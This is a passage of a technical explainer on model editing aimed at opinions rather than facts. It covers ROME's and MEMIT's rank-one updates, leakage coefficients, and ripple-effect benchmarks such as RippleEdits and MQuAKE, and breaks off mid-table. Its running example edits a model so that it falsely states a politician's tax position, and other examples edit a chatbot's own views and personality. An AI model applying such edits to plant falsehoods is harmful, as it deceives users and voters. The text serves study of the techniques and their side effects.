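# Locality and Ripple Effects When Model Editing Targets Opinions

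## What model editing promises, and what counts as an opinion

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, is a family of techniques for changing what a language model answers about one matter without retraining it. Researchers developed it on facts, such as which city a landmark is in, which sport an athlete plays, or who holds an office. By their standard, a good edit produces the new answer however a user words the question and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. Some of them have since applied the same techniques to opinions, from politicians' positions to the views a chatbot gives as its own. It is harder to tell which answers are unrelated when the edit changes an opinion than when it changes a fact.

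### Weights, layers and facts

A large language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these predictions. GPT-J, which many editing experiments use, has six billion weights. Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers through which every token passes as a vector, a long list of numbers. The two main parts of a layer are the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward module, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

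Researchers who edit models care about the MLP because it may store facts. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 2021 proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues that an MLP works rather like a lookup table. A pattern in the text activates a "key" in the first matrix, and the corresponding "value" in the second matrix makes certain next words more likely. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found that MLPs in the middle layers play a decisive part in recalling a fact while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. If this account is right, a small change to one matrix might replace one fact. But Zhang and colleagues note an argument that MLP neurons can show readable patterns without "storing" knowledge in any ordinary sense.

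The practical motive for editing is that a model's information stops at the date of its training data, and some of it was wrong to begin with. Retraining a large model because a country has a new prime minister is too expensive to make sense. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a few new examples, costs less, but the model may overfit to those examples or lose things it handled well before (catastrophic forgetting). *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of changes in the world that call for quick, targeted updates: new heads of state, and shifts in public sentiment on a topic. So opinion was part of the case for editing from early on, though most of the work focused on facts.

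Model editing methods usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, use the triple (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball); an edit changes the object to baseball and keeps the rest. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, adapt the triple to politics as (figure, issue, opinion). In one of their examples, an edit makes a model answer that Kamala Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy. Harris has supported them, so the edit plants a falsehood, and Cao and colleagues study it as a form of manipulation.

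### What should change and what should not

The edit scope is the set of questions whose answers ought to change because of an edit. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, put the goal in one formula:

$$
f_e(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}
$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $f_e$ the edited one, $x$ a question and $y_e$ the new answer. The top line is a little too simple because it gives every in-scope question the same answer. Under the edit, the correct answer is "no" if a user asks whether Harris supports the tax and "yes" if the user asks whether she opposes it, and both questions are in scope.

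Locality is the degree to which an edit leaves answers outside its scope unchanged. Meng and colleagues call it specificity. Yao and colleagues measure it as the share of out-of-scope questions on which the edited model gives the same output as the original. Because the comparison is with the original model and not the truth, preserving a wrong answer counts as a success. For example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, a small older model, to say that the physicist Pierre Curie's field was medicine. After edits with two rival methods, the model also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine. After an edit with their own method, ROME, it still called Millikan an astronomer, as it had before.

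Millikan's move into medicine is an example of leakage, an unwanted change outside the edit scope. Propagation is a wanted change in answers that follow from the edited one. Yao and colleagues test for propagation, which they call portability. In their example, an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. When asked where he lived as a student, the model should now answer Ann Arbor instead of Dublin. An edit's ripple effect is the set of further changes it implies for related answers, whether or not the model makes them.

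The table sorts some questions about the Harris edit, most of them adapted from the tests of Cao and colleagues.

| Question | Should the answer change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How does Harris feel about taxing rich people more? | Yes | Same question in other words |
| Does Harris support higher taxes on the wealthy? | Yes, to "no" | Same position, opposite wording |
| What has Harris said or done on this issue? | Yes | The old evidence contradicts the new answer |
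| Does Harris agree with a senator who wants the tax? | Yes, to "no" | It follows from the edited position |
| What is Harris's opinion on LGBTQ+ rights? | No | Same person, different issue |
| What is John Kerry's view of higher taxes on the wealthy? | No | Same issue, different person |
| Would Harris raise the inheritance tax? | Unclear | Related, but no rule settles it |

Supporting evidence matters more when an edit changes a politician's position than when it changes a landmark's location. A model asked for a politician's position will typically cite a supporting vote or speech, as Cao and colleagues observe, whereas a model asked where the Space Needle is can stop at "Seattle". If an edit changes the stated position but not the evidence, the answer contradicts itself within a few sentences. No true evidence exists for a false position, so fully propagating the Harris edit requires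 the model to invent speeches and votes, which only a propagandist would want. But an honest editor also wants full propagation when correcting an outdated position.

The questions about Harris on LGBTQ+ rights and Kerry on taxes are neighbourhood prompts, which are close to the edited question but should keep their original answers. Together they test whether the edit might leak to the same person's views on other issues or to other people's views on the same issue. Distant questions would make the test easier to pass but less useful. In one set of tests, Mitchell and colleagues pair an edit about a software licence with a question about which continent a mountain is on, and even a fairly clumsy edit could leave that answer intact. Meng and colleagues likewise warn that damage is most likely to show on neighbouring subjects, so a test built from random facts will barely detect it.

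The inheritance tax raises a different problem. A politician who opposes higher taxes on the wealthy will probably oppose that one too, but this isn't certain. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope of an edit "may be unknown or ambiguous". They supply examples of questions inside and outside the scope, and the editor learns the boundary from them. This works as engineering, but it means that whoever picks the examples decides what the edit implies. For an opinion, that decision can be a substantive political or moral judgment.

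### Ways of making an edit

The methods that recur in the literature fall into five families:

- Locate-then-edit methods identify the MLP layers that matter for an answer and rewrite weights there by a calculated update. ROME changes one layer for one fact; MEMIT, its successor, spreads thousands of edits over several layers.
- Constrained fine-tuning continues ordinary training but limits what can move. FT-M trains a single MLP layer, while LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices beside them.
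- Learned editors use a second network to plan the change. In MEND, which *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) introduced, that network takes the raw fine-tuning gradient (the direction in which training would push the weights) and turns it into a more targeted update. *PropMEND* (2025) extends the method with propagation as the aim.
- External memory leaves the model as it is. SERAC, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, stores edits in a separate list, and a classifier estimates whether a new question falls within the scope of any of them. If the probability reaches one half, a small second model answers; otherwise the original does.
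- Editing through the prompt, as in IKE, places the new fact and some worked examples in front of the user's question.

SERAC and IKE count as editing only in the wide sense, since they leave the model's weights unchanged. SERAC is the only method here with a separate component that decides the edit scope. With ROME, MEND and FT-M, the scope is whatever the weight change produces.

Editing is quick once the preparation is done. Yao and colleagues found that ten edits on GPT-J took about half a second with MEND, five seconds with SERAC and two and a half minutes with ROME. But MEND first needed more than seven hours of training and SERAC more than thirty-six, and ROME needs statistics about the model that can take hours or days to compute.

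### Four targets that go by the name of opinion

Researchers who write about editing opinions use "opinion" to mean at least four different things. Only one of these, the recorded position, can be checked against evidence outside the model.

A recorded position is a public figure's documented stance on an issue. Cao and colleagues call these "factual opinions" and take them from OnTheIssues, a website that assigns American politicians a stance based on their speeches, votes and policy decisions. The Harris example is a recorded position, so one can check the claim about Harris, but not whether the wealthy should pay more. Neighbouring answers can be checked in the same way, which makes propagation and leakage comparatively easy to define.

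Moral judgments have no such record. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) writes them as an action, a verb and a judgment, deliberately imitating the factual triple. In one case, "confessing to a mistake" demonstrates "accountability" before the edit and "self-incrimination" after it. The resemblance to a factual edit is partly superficial. The Eiffel Tower cannot be in both Paris and Rome, so the new answer excludes the old, but a confession can both show accountability and incriminate the person who makes it. Another edit changes what funding wildlife conservation protects from biodiversity to tourism, and it may well protect both. A model that gave the old judgment after such an edit would fail the test without contradicting itself.

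A model's own opinion is the view it gives when a user asks what it thinks. Mitchell and colleagues built ConvSent, an early test of editing such opinions, in which each edit names a topic and a sentiment. When they instructed a small chatbot to be negative about bananas, its answers changed from saying it loved them to saying they were too sweet. Another edit changed its answers about vaccines from distrust to approval. Although there is a great deal of evidence about whether vaccines work, there is none about what a chatbot "really" thinks of them, so a tester can only check whether the sentiment matches the instruction and whether answers on other topics stay the same.

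Even testing locality needs care with opinions, because the model may have no settled view to preserve. *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an unedited model that may be lukewarm about the band Coldplay in one reply and a huge fan in the next. A different reply after an edit therefore does not prove that the edit leaked. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues score locality on ConvSent by comparing the whole probability distribution over outputs before and after the edit, while for facts they compare the answers themselves.

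Personality traits are the broadest target, and researchers disagree about the edit scope, which changes what locality means. Mao and colleagues edit extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism as it shows in an opinion on one named topic. A model edited for neuroticism produces an opinion about feeling overwhelmed by the hype around Coldplay, but its answers on every other topic should stay the same. They count this clear boundary as a feature of the task, though it is a strange one for a trait, since personality ordinarily means what a person carries from one topic to the next. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, try to shift how the model replies in conversation generally. They apply a variant of ROME with the word "I" as the subject, where a factual edit would have "France", and use twelve edits built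 on personality questionnaires. Mao and colleagues would count a change in tone on an unrelated topic as leakage, whereas Hwang and colleagues intend it.

### How opinions became a target

ConvSent appeared in 2022, but for some time there was almost no other work like it. That same year, Meng and colleagues wrote that they had studied factual associations but not other kinds of learned belief. In their 2023 survey, Yao and colleagues included personality, emotions, opinions and beliefs among the things model editing could target. They called these "somewhat explored", then described them as "relatively uncharted territories" and left them out. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, a forum post that drew on the survey, listed them as not explored at all. It recommended starting with them, on the ground that editing facts alone would not make a model safe. In the post's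 example, a chatbot with every fact about poisonous mushrooms removed could still persuade a user that foraging needs no precautions.

Most of the tests came after that. Mao and colleagues published their personality benchmark in October 2023, and *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) reused its setting for a harder case, in which the model is prompted for one personality and edited toward another. Ripa and Davies did their research in 2024 but published it in 2026. They hoped that editing would adjust a model to different moral outlooks with "surgical precision" and fewer resources than the usual training on human feedback. Cao and colleagues followed in June 2026 with a test on recorded positions. They worried instead that someone might use such a precise tool to change what voters hear about a candidate.

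## How ROME and MEMIT change a model's weights

ROME and MEMIT take a sentence with a new ending, such as a false statement of Harris's position on taxes, and compute a change to one or more weight matrices that makes the model produce that ending. The arithmetic is short, and working through it gives fairly definite predictions about which other opinions will also change.

### Causal tracing

ROME edits a single MLP, which Meng and colleagues chose using causal tracing. This method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, they record every internal vector while the model predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which obscures the subject and will probably make the model answer wrongly. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one vector from the clean run,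 at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information needed for the prediction.

They traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the MLP outputs around that point recovered 6.6 points, against 1.6 for the attention outputs. This is why ROME edits an MLP at the last token of the subject. In some cases, however, an earlier token was decisive, such as "Mitsubishi" for the location of Mitsubishi Electric and "Madame" for Madame de Montesson's place of death.

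Tracing proved a poor guide to which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, then edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. It should have been positive if edits work by overwriting a fact where tracing finds it. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but the edits still worked. Even in variants of the task that resemble tracing more closely, including erasing a fact and reinforcing one, tracing never explained more than about 3% of additional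 variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They tested only short factual prompts on models of up to six billion parameters, and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. Still, their result is a reason for caution about opinions, because a change in the model's stated position after an edit to one layer does not show that the layer stored that position.

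They do credit causal tracing with one useful finding, that the subject's last token matters. ROME works better when it edits at that token than at others. The predictions about leakage below depend mostly on the choice of token, so they hold whether or not MLPs "store" anything.

### From a sentence to two vectors

Let $W$ be the second matrix of the chosen MLP. Meng and colleagues call its input vector the key and its output vector the value. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600. To make an edit, ROME needs the key that represents the subject and a value that will lead the model to the new answer.

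The subject key $k_*$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the subject's name. It varies somewhat with the words before the name, because attention has already mixed them in. ROME therefore generates short random openings $x_j$, puts the name $s$ after each, and averages the keys:

$$
k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)
$$

The published implementation uses 20 openings, half five tokens long and half ten. Without openings, the overall editing score on GPT-2 XL was 86.1 instead of 89.2, and adding more than 20 barely helped. The calculation uses only the text up to the end of the name, so for an edit about Harris and taxes, the key represents "Harris" and not taxes.

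The relation and the new answer come in through the value vector $v_*$. Here ROME leaves the weights alone and searches for a vector $z$ that produces the new answer when it replaces the MLP's output at the end of the subject's name. The search takes at most 20 steps of gradient descent on this loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)
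$$

$P$ denotes the original model's probabilities, and $P_z$ denotes the probabilities with $z$ substituted. In the first term, $p$ is the prompt and $o_*$ is the new answer, so the loss falls as the new answer becomes more likely. The second term is a penalty with weight $\beta$. Its prompt $p'$ has the form "Kamala Harris is a", and the KL divergence measures how far the model's next-word predictions have moved from the original ones.

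The penalty is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, in which an edit to one property changes what kind of thing the subject is. When they used constrained fine-tuning to move Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL began to describe the island as a university campus. ROME's penalty reduces this drift but does not eliminate it. After a ROME edit that credited the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, the same model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

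The penalty does little to protect a politician's other positions. It helps keep the likely continuations of "Kamala Harris is a" steady, such as "politician" or "Democrat", and this may protect those positions indirectly. But no term in the loss covers abortion or policing, so a value vector could change what the model says about her views on both and still incur little penalty, provided the model still called her a Democrat.

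### The rank-one update

ROME now has to change $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$ while other keys produce almost what they did before. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, write the problem in a form that also fits MEMIT:

$$
\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K_0 - W K_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*
$$

The columns of $K_0$ are keys whose outputs should stay as they are. The constraint demands that the edit succeed exactly, and the minimisation then picks the least disruptive matrix among those that satisfy it. The solution has a closed form, meaning that one can calculate it directly without further training:

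$$
\hat W = W + (v_* - W k_*)\,\frac{k_*^{T} C^{-1}}{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad C = K_0 K_0^{T}
$$

The term $v_* - Wk_*$ is a column of 1,600 numbers, the difference between the target output and the layer's current output. The fraction is a row of 6,400 numbers. A column times a row is a matrix of rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing. Even so, the edit can change all of the roughly ten million weights in $W$.

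The matrix $C$, loosely the covariance of the model's keys, shows the directions they usually point in. Nobody has a list of the keys that matter to a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys recorded while the model processed Wikipedia articles. They sample every kind of token, not just names. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ turns the update away from common directions, where a change would affect how the model processes much other text.

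### MEMIT: many edits across several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and later edits disturb earlier ones. On GPT-J it did well up to about ten edits in a row and was already deteriorating at 32. MEMIT solves for all the edits together. It drops the demand that each succeed exactly and instead minimises the total squared error:

$$
\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K_0 - W K_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K_1 - V_1\|^2
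$$

$K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the subject keys and value vectors of all the edits, one per column. The closed form resembles ROME's:

$$
\hat W = W + (V_1 - W K_1)\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[k k^{T}]
$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the old outputs get relative to the new ones. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value.

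MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which is meant to do less harm than making one large change to a single matrix. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. For each edit, it first finds the vector that would produce the new answer if it appeared at the subject's last token in layer 8. It then updates the layers from lowest to highest to close the gap between the current vector and this target. The update at layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference, the one at layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each update because changing one layer alters the keys in the layers above.

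The choice between the two formulas makes little difference for a single edit, but MEMIT has an advantage in large batches. When Gupta and colleagues restricted both methods to one layer and made 1,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the neighbourhood scores were 81.9 for ROME and 82.1 for MEMIT. On GPT-2 XL, they were 75.3 and 75.2.

The neighbourhood score, the original measure of specificity, comes from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. After an edit, researchers prompt the model about other subjects that share the edited subject's true answer. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they might prompt it for the location of the Louvre. The score is the percentage of such prompts on which the model still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome".

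| Model | Method | Edits in the model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 1 | 78.1 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 1 | 83.0 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 10,000 | 83.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 10,000 | 83.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) | MEMIT | 10,000 | 81.6 | 70.8 |

These were strong results in 2022. Unconstrained fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-J brought the score down to 10.3 after a single edit. After 10,000 edits, ROME scored 50.2, no better than choosing between the two answers at random, whereas MEMIT lost about ten points. MEMIT does less well when it edits facts one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that its neighbourhood score on GPT-J declines continuously over such a sequence.

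All these scores concern other subjects. In the Harris example, they correspond to asking what John Kerry thinks of the same tax, not what Harris thinks about something else.

### How far an edit leaks

The closed form for ROME shows what happens to every other key. Multiply the new matrix by any key $k$:

$$
\hat W k = W k + a(k)\,(v_* - W k_*), \qquad a(k) = \frac{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{T} C^{-1} k_*}
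$$

The layer's output for a key $k$ changes by $a(k)$ times the full edit. The subject key has $a(k) = 1$. A key with $a(k) = 0.5$ gets half the edit, and a key with $a(k) = 0$ gets none. The value can also be negative or greater than 1.

Suppose keys had only two components, with $k_* = (1,1)$ and another key $k = (1,0)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 2, so $a(k) = 0.5$. Now let $C$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, so that keys vary much more along the first component. Its inverse has entries 0.25 and 1, which makes the numerator 0.25 and the denominator 1.25, and the leakage $a(k)$ falls to 0.2. But for the key $(0,1)$, which lies along the component where keys vary less, the same change in $C$ raises $a$ from 0.5 to 0.8. ROME therefore reduces an edit's effect on text that is common in its sample partly by increasing the effect on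 text that is rare in it.

The same ratio applies when MEMIT makes one edit in one layer. Its softer objective shrinks the whole update slightly, but the shift at $k$ is still $a(k)$ times the shift at $k_*$. When MEMIT edits several layers, each layer has its own $a$ because it has its own keys and covariance. The contributions of multiple edits add up, which is consistent with the steady decline under repeated editing.

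*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derived this coefficient and measured it between 128 CounterFact subjects in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama models. Most values were close to zero, especially in larger models, which favors locality between unrelated subjects. But every layer of every model had some overlap, and a few pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a coefficient above 0.95. If an editor changes one man's native language to French in that layer, the model will give French for the other too.

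Hu and colleagues attribute such pairs to a close relation in meaning, since both men are native Russian speakers. The shared ending of their surnames may explain the overlap instead. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first MLP responds only to the current token. The two surnames end in the same letters and probably in the same token, which would make their keys identical. Another pair with a coefficient of 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", also ends alike. In the middle layers, which ROME and MEMIT normally edit, the key contains more of the full name. Keys still overlap there, though, and Hu and colleagues found more overlap in later layers than in early ones.

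The ratio also explains a well-known bug in which a single ROME edit occasionally broke a model, leaving it to repeat one word endlessly. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced this to the published code, which used the averaged key in some places of the formula and the key from the bare prompt in others. This mixture forces the edit to succeed on the bare prompt however little that prompt's key resembles the average. If $a$ for the bare key is 0.01, the code makes the update a hundred times too large.

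Their corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. Over 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, it raised the neighbourhood score from 75.8 to 80.6. When they made the 5,000 edits one after another in the same model, the share that worked rose from 62.4% to 97.9%. So some of the leakage in early ROME results came from the code rather than the method.

Consistent keys create a problem of their own. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that, after a similar correction, the edits that used to break models often failed to take effect on the bare prompt, because its key was too far from the average key. Putting one of the random openings before the prompt restored the success rate to 100% on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The ratio that describes leakage to other subjects therefore also determines whether an edit reaches its own subject in a new context.

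### What the formula predicts for opinions

The models in these experiments process text from left to right, so the vector at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The questions "What is Harris's opinion on abortion?" and "What is Harris's opinion on gun control?" are identical up to and including "Harris", so they have the same key at that token and the same $a(k)$. An edit about taxes therefore applies to both questions as strongly as it does to a question about taxes in the same form. A better estimate of $C$ cannot separate questions that share a key, and neither can AlphaEdit, a later variant of MEMIT that restricts updates to directions orthogonal to the preserved keys.

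Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, confirmed that the keys coincide when sentences begin with the same subject, with an average distance of zero between them. They then used MEMIT to insert batches of invented facts about one John Smith. Success dropped sharply with only two facts in the batch and fell below 50% with ten, because a matrix cannot return two different outputs for one input. Batches about different people did not have this problem, but a batch that rewrote one politician's stance on ten issues would.

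An edit can affect the processing of every question about Harris without changing every answer. It shifts the vector at "Harris", but the layers above combine that vector with the rest of the question and may still produce the old answer about abortion. MEMIT-Merge, the remedy that Dong and colleagues propose, relies on this. It searches for a single value vector that serves all the new facts about a subject. With 100 facts about John Smith, Llama-3-8B then gave the new answer 71% of the time, up from 38% with ordinary MEMIT. One vector can evidently encode many answers, from which later layers select. The formula shows that the edit could change any of Harris's positions, but an experiment is needed to find out how many it does change.

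When ROME or MEMIT edits one fact about a subject, a large share of the model's answers about the subject's other properties change too. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended CounterFact with questions about those other properties. It scored how often the model still preferred its original answer to the newly inserted one, so an unedited model scores 100 by construction. After single ROME edits, the score was 41.1 on GPT-2 XL, 48.5 on GPT-J and 53.6 on Llama-2. MEMIT scored 61.3 on GPT-2 XL, but its edits were also weaker and survived rewording less often than ROME's. In one example, after a ROME edit changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, the model's answer for his club changed from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua.

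The ROME score on GPT-2 XL means that the inserted answer outranked the original one on most questions about the subject's other properties, a failure that the neighbourhood score of about 76 in the same experiment did not reveal. There is reason to expect this failure to be worse for opinions. The later layers have some basis for rejecting "Chinese" as an answer to "Which club does Messi play for?", even if they then produce a Chinese club, because a nationality is not a club. They would lack that basis for rejecting "opposes", which is a possible answer about a politician's position on any issue. This is an inference from how the method works, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

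Liu and colleagues' own method, RETS, edits a later MLP at the last token of the relation instead of at the subject. By that token, the model has processed both the subject and the relation. On GPT-2 XL, this raised the score for the subject's other properties from ROME's 41.1 to 78.5. But the score for other subjects fell from 76.0 to 68.6, and to 35.1 without an extra term that protects them. Fewer rewordings of the prompt triggered the edit as well (71.5%, against 96.4% for ROME). In politics, an edit tied to the issue instead of the name would disturb Harris's other positions less, but it would disturb other politicians' views on the same tax more.

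The edit probably won't affect a question that never names the subject. Suppose a user asks what the 2024 Democratic presidential nominee thinks of higher taxes on the wealthy. The model may identify the nominee as Harris, but the key at the end of that description has no particular reason to resemble the key at "Harris". If $a(k)$ is small, the model will give its old answer. But if the question uses "she" and "Harris" appears earlier in the conversation, the edit has already taken effect at her name, and attention can carry that effect forward to the pronoun.

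The factual experiments support this only indirectly. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The same paper reports high paraphrase scores, 96.4 on GPT-2 XL and 99.1 on GPT-J, but these are not evidence against the prediction because, as Hase and colleagues point out, the paraphrases in CounterFact always keep the exact wording of the subject. The scores show that an edit still works when the words around the name change, which is the purpose of averaging over random openings.

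This problem should affect moral judgments more than politicians' positions, because an action has no proper name. If the edited subject is "confessing to a mistake", ROME takes the key at the last token, "mistake". A question about "owning up to an error" raises the same moral issue but produces a different key. The edit might also partly affect "covering up a mistake", which describes nearly the opposite conduct but ends in the same word. The size of that effect depends on how much of the phrase the early layers have gathered into the last token.

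An edit keyed to the word "I", like those of Hwang and colleagues, should affect much of what a model says about itself, because most self-descriptions contain that word. Later tests on chatbots, politicians' positions and moral judgments provide evidence on how far each of these predictions holds.

An "I" edit should also apply less evenly than a "Harris" edit. In a question about Harris, the issue usually follows the name, so it cannot affect the key. But in a chatbot's reply, the user's question comes before "I", so the key may differ from topic to topic and the edit may have a stronger effect on some than on others. The edit would affect phrases such as "my view" or "as an AI" only if it carried over from another token. Users also write "I" about themselves, and so do characters in the stories a model composes, so a change meant for the chatbot's personality could alter how it continues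 a letter or a first-person novel. If the editor estimates $C$ from Wikipedia, where people seldom write in the first person, the formula will also protect such text less than encyclopaedic prose.

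## What should follow from an edit, and how ripple tests check it

The formulas for ROME and MEMIT predict which answers an edit can change, but not which answers it should change. For facts, researchers look up the answers that should change in a database, and their tests now give a fairly detailed picture of how edits spread. Nobody has a comparable database for opinions. What opposing a tax implies about welfare is partly a philosophical question, a kind that researchers didn't have to answer when testing factual edits.

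### RippleEdits

The best-known test is RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits that Roi Cohen and colleagues published in 2023 in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They drew the edits from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation, and object. Some edits are facts that had recently entered the database. Others concern random or popular entities, and for these they swapped the true object for a false one of the same type. They followed Wikidata's links from each edited triple to related facts, used rules to work out which of these the edit should change, and used templates to turn them into questions. They kept a question for a given model only if the model already gave correct answers about the other facts needed to answer it.

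One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows how each of the six criteria applies to this edit, with a rough counterpart for the Harris edit.

| Criterion | Question after the Prince edit | Right answer | Counterpart for the Harris edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Now includes Prince | Does Harris support higher taxes on the wealthy? |
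| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Carminowe's profession | Does Harris agree with a senator who wants the tax? |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe | What does the 2024 Democratic presidential nominee think of the tax? |
| Subject aliasing | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe | What does Kamala Devi Harris think of the tax? |
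| Preservation | Who else is a sibling of Prince? | Tyka Nelson, as before | None, if a person has only one position on an issue |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Mattie Shaw, as before | What is Harris's opinion on LGBTQ+ rights? |

Preservation and relation specificity measure locality, and the other four criteria measure propagation. Relation specificity tests whether unrelated facts about the edited subject stay the same, which the neighbourhood score does not measure because it only covers other subjects.

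Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on models from GPT-2 XL to much larger ones, and none of the methods changed related facts consistently. The best scores came from a baseline that left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *RIPPLECOT* that models struggled most with the two kinds of compositional question.

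In-context editing has not outperformed weight editing in every test. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on RippleEdits with Vicuna-7B, a model tuned for conversation, in-context editing scored 82.0%, against 68.7% for ROME and 59.3% for MEMIT. With GPT-J, it scored only 26.1%, while the two weight editors scored about 50%. But *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that retrieval, which looks up the relevant edit and inserts it into the prompt, outperformed every other method tried on GPT-J. On Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval scored 43.8%, ROME 14.5% and AlphaEdit 16.8%. Since the two studies ranked the methods differently on the same model, GPT-J, prompt wording and scoring must matter a good deal.

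### Chains of facts

MQuAKE, which Zexuan Zhong and colleagues also published in 2023, extends composition to questions that need two, three or four facts in a row. If an edit makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, the model should answer "British" when asked the citizenship of the author of *Misery*. It has to recall the edited fact and then recall Dawkins's citizenship.

Weight editing does badly at this. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-J answered 18.1% of MQuAKE's counterfactual questions correctly after ROME edits and 12.3% after MEMIT edits, even though they asked each question in three wordings and required only one right answer. Their own method left the weights unchanged and gave the model five worked examples, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer. With this method, GPT-J reached 81.7% and Vicuna-7B 87.3%. The examples came from MQuAKE, so they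 also showed the model the style of the test, but a gap this large suggests that many failures come from not connecting facts the model can state individually.

Propagation and leakage need separate scores because a model can connect the new fact to others and still apply it where it doesn't belong. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT overfitted to the edited subject more than half of the time on every model tested, yet the edited models showed substantial ability to combine the new fact with others. If the two scores were averaged, a model that gives the new answer to every question about the subject could still do reasonably well.

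### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The next table gives separate percentage scores for edits about popular entities. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, made 100 single edits with each method and don't name the model in their table. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, used 120 edits on LLaMA2-7B and did not measure logical generalization.

| Test | Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
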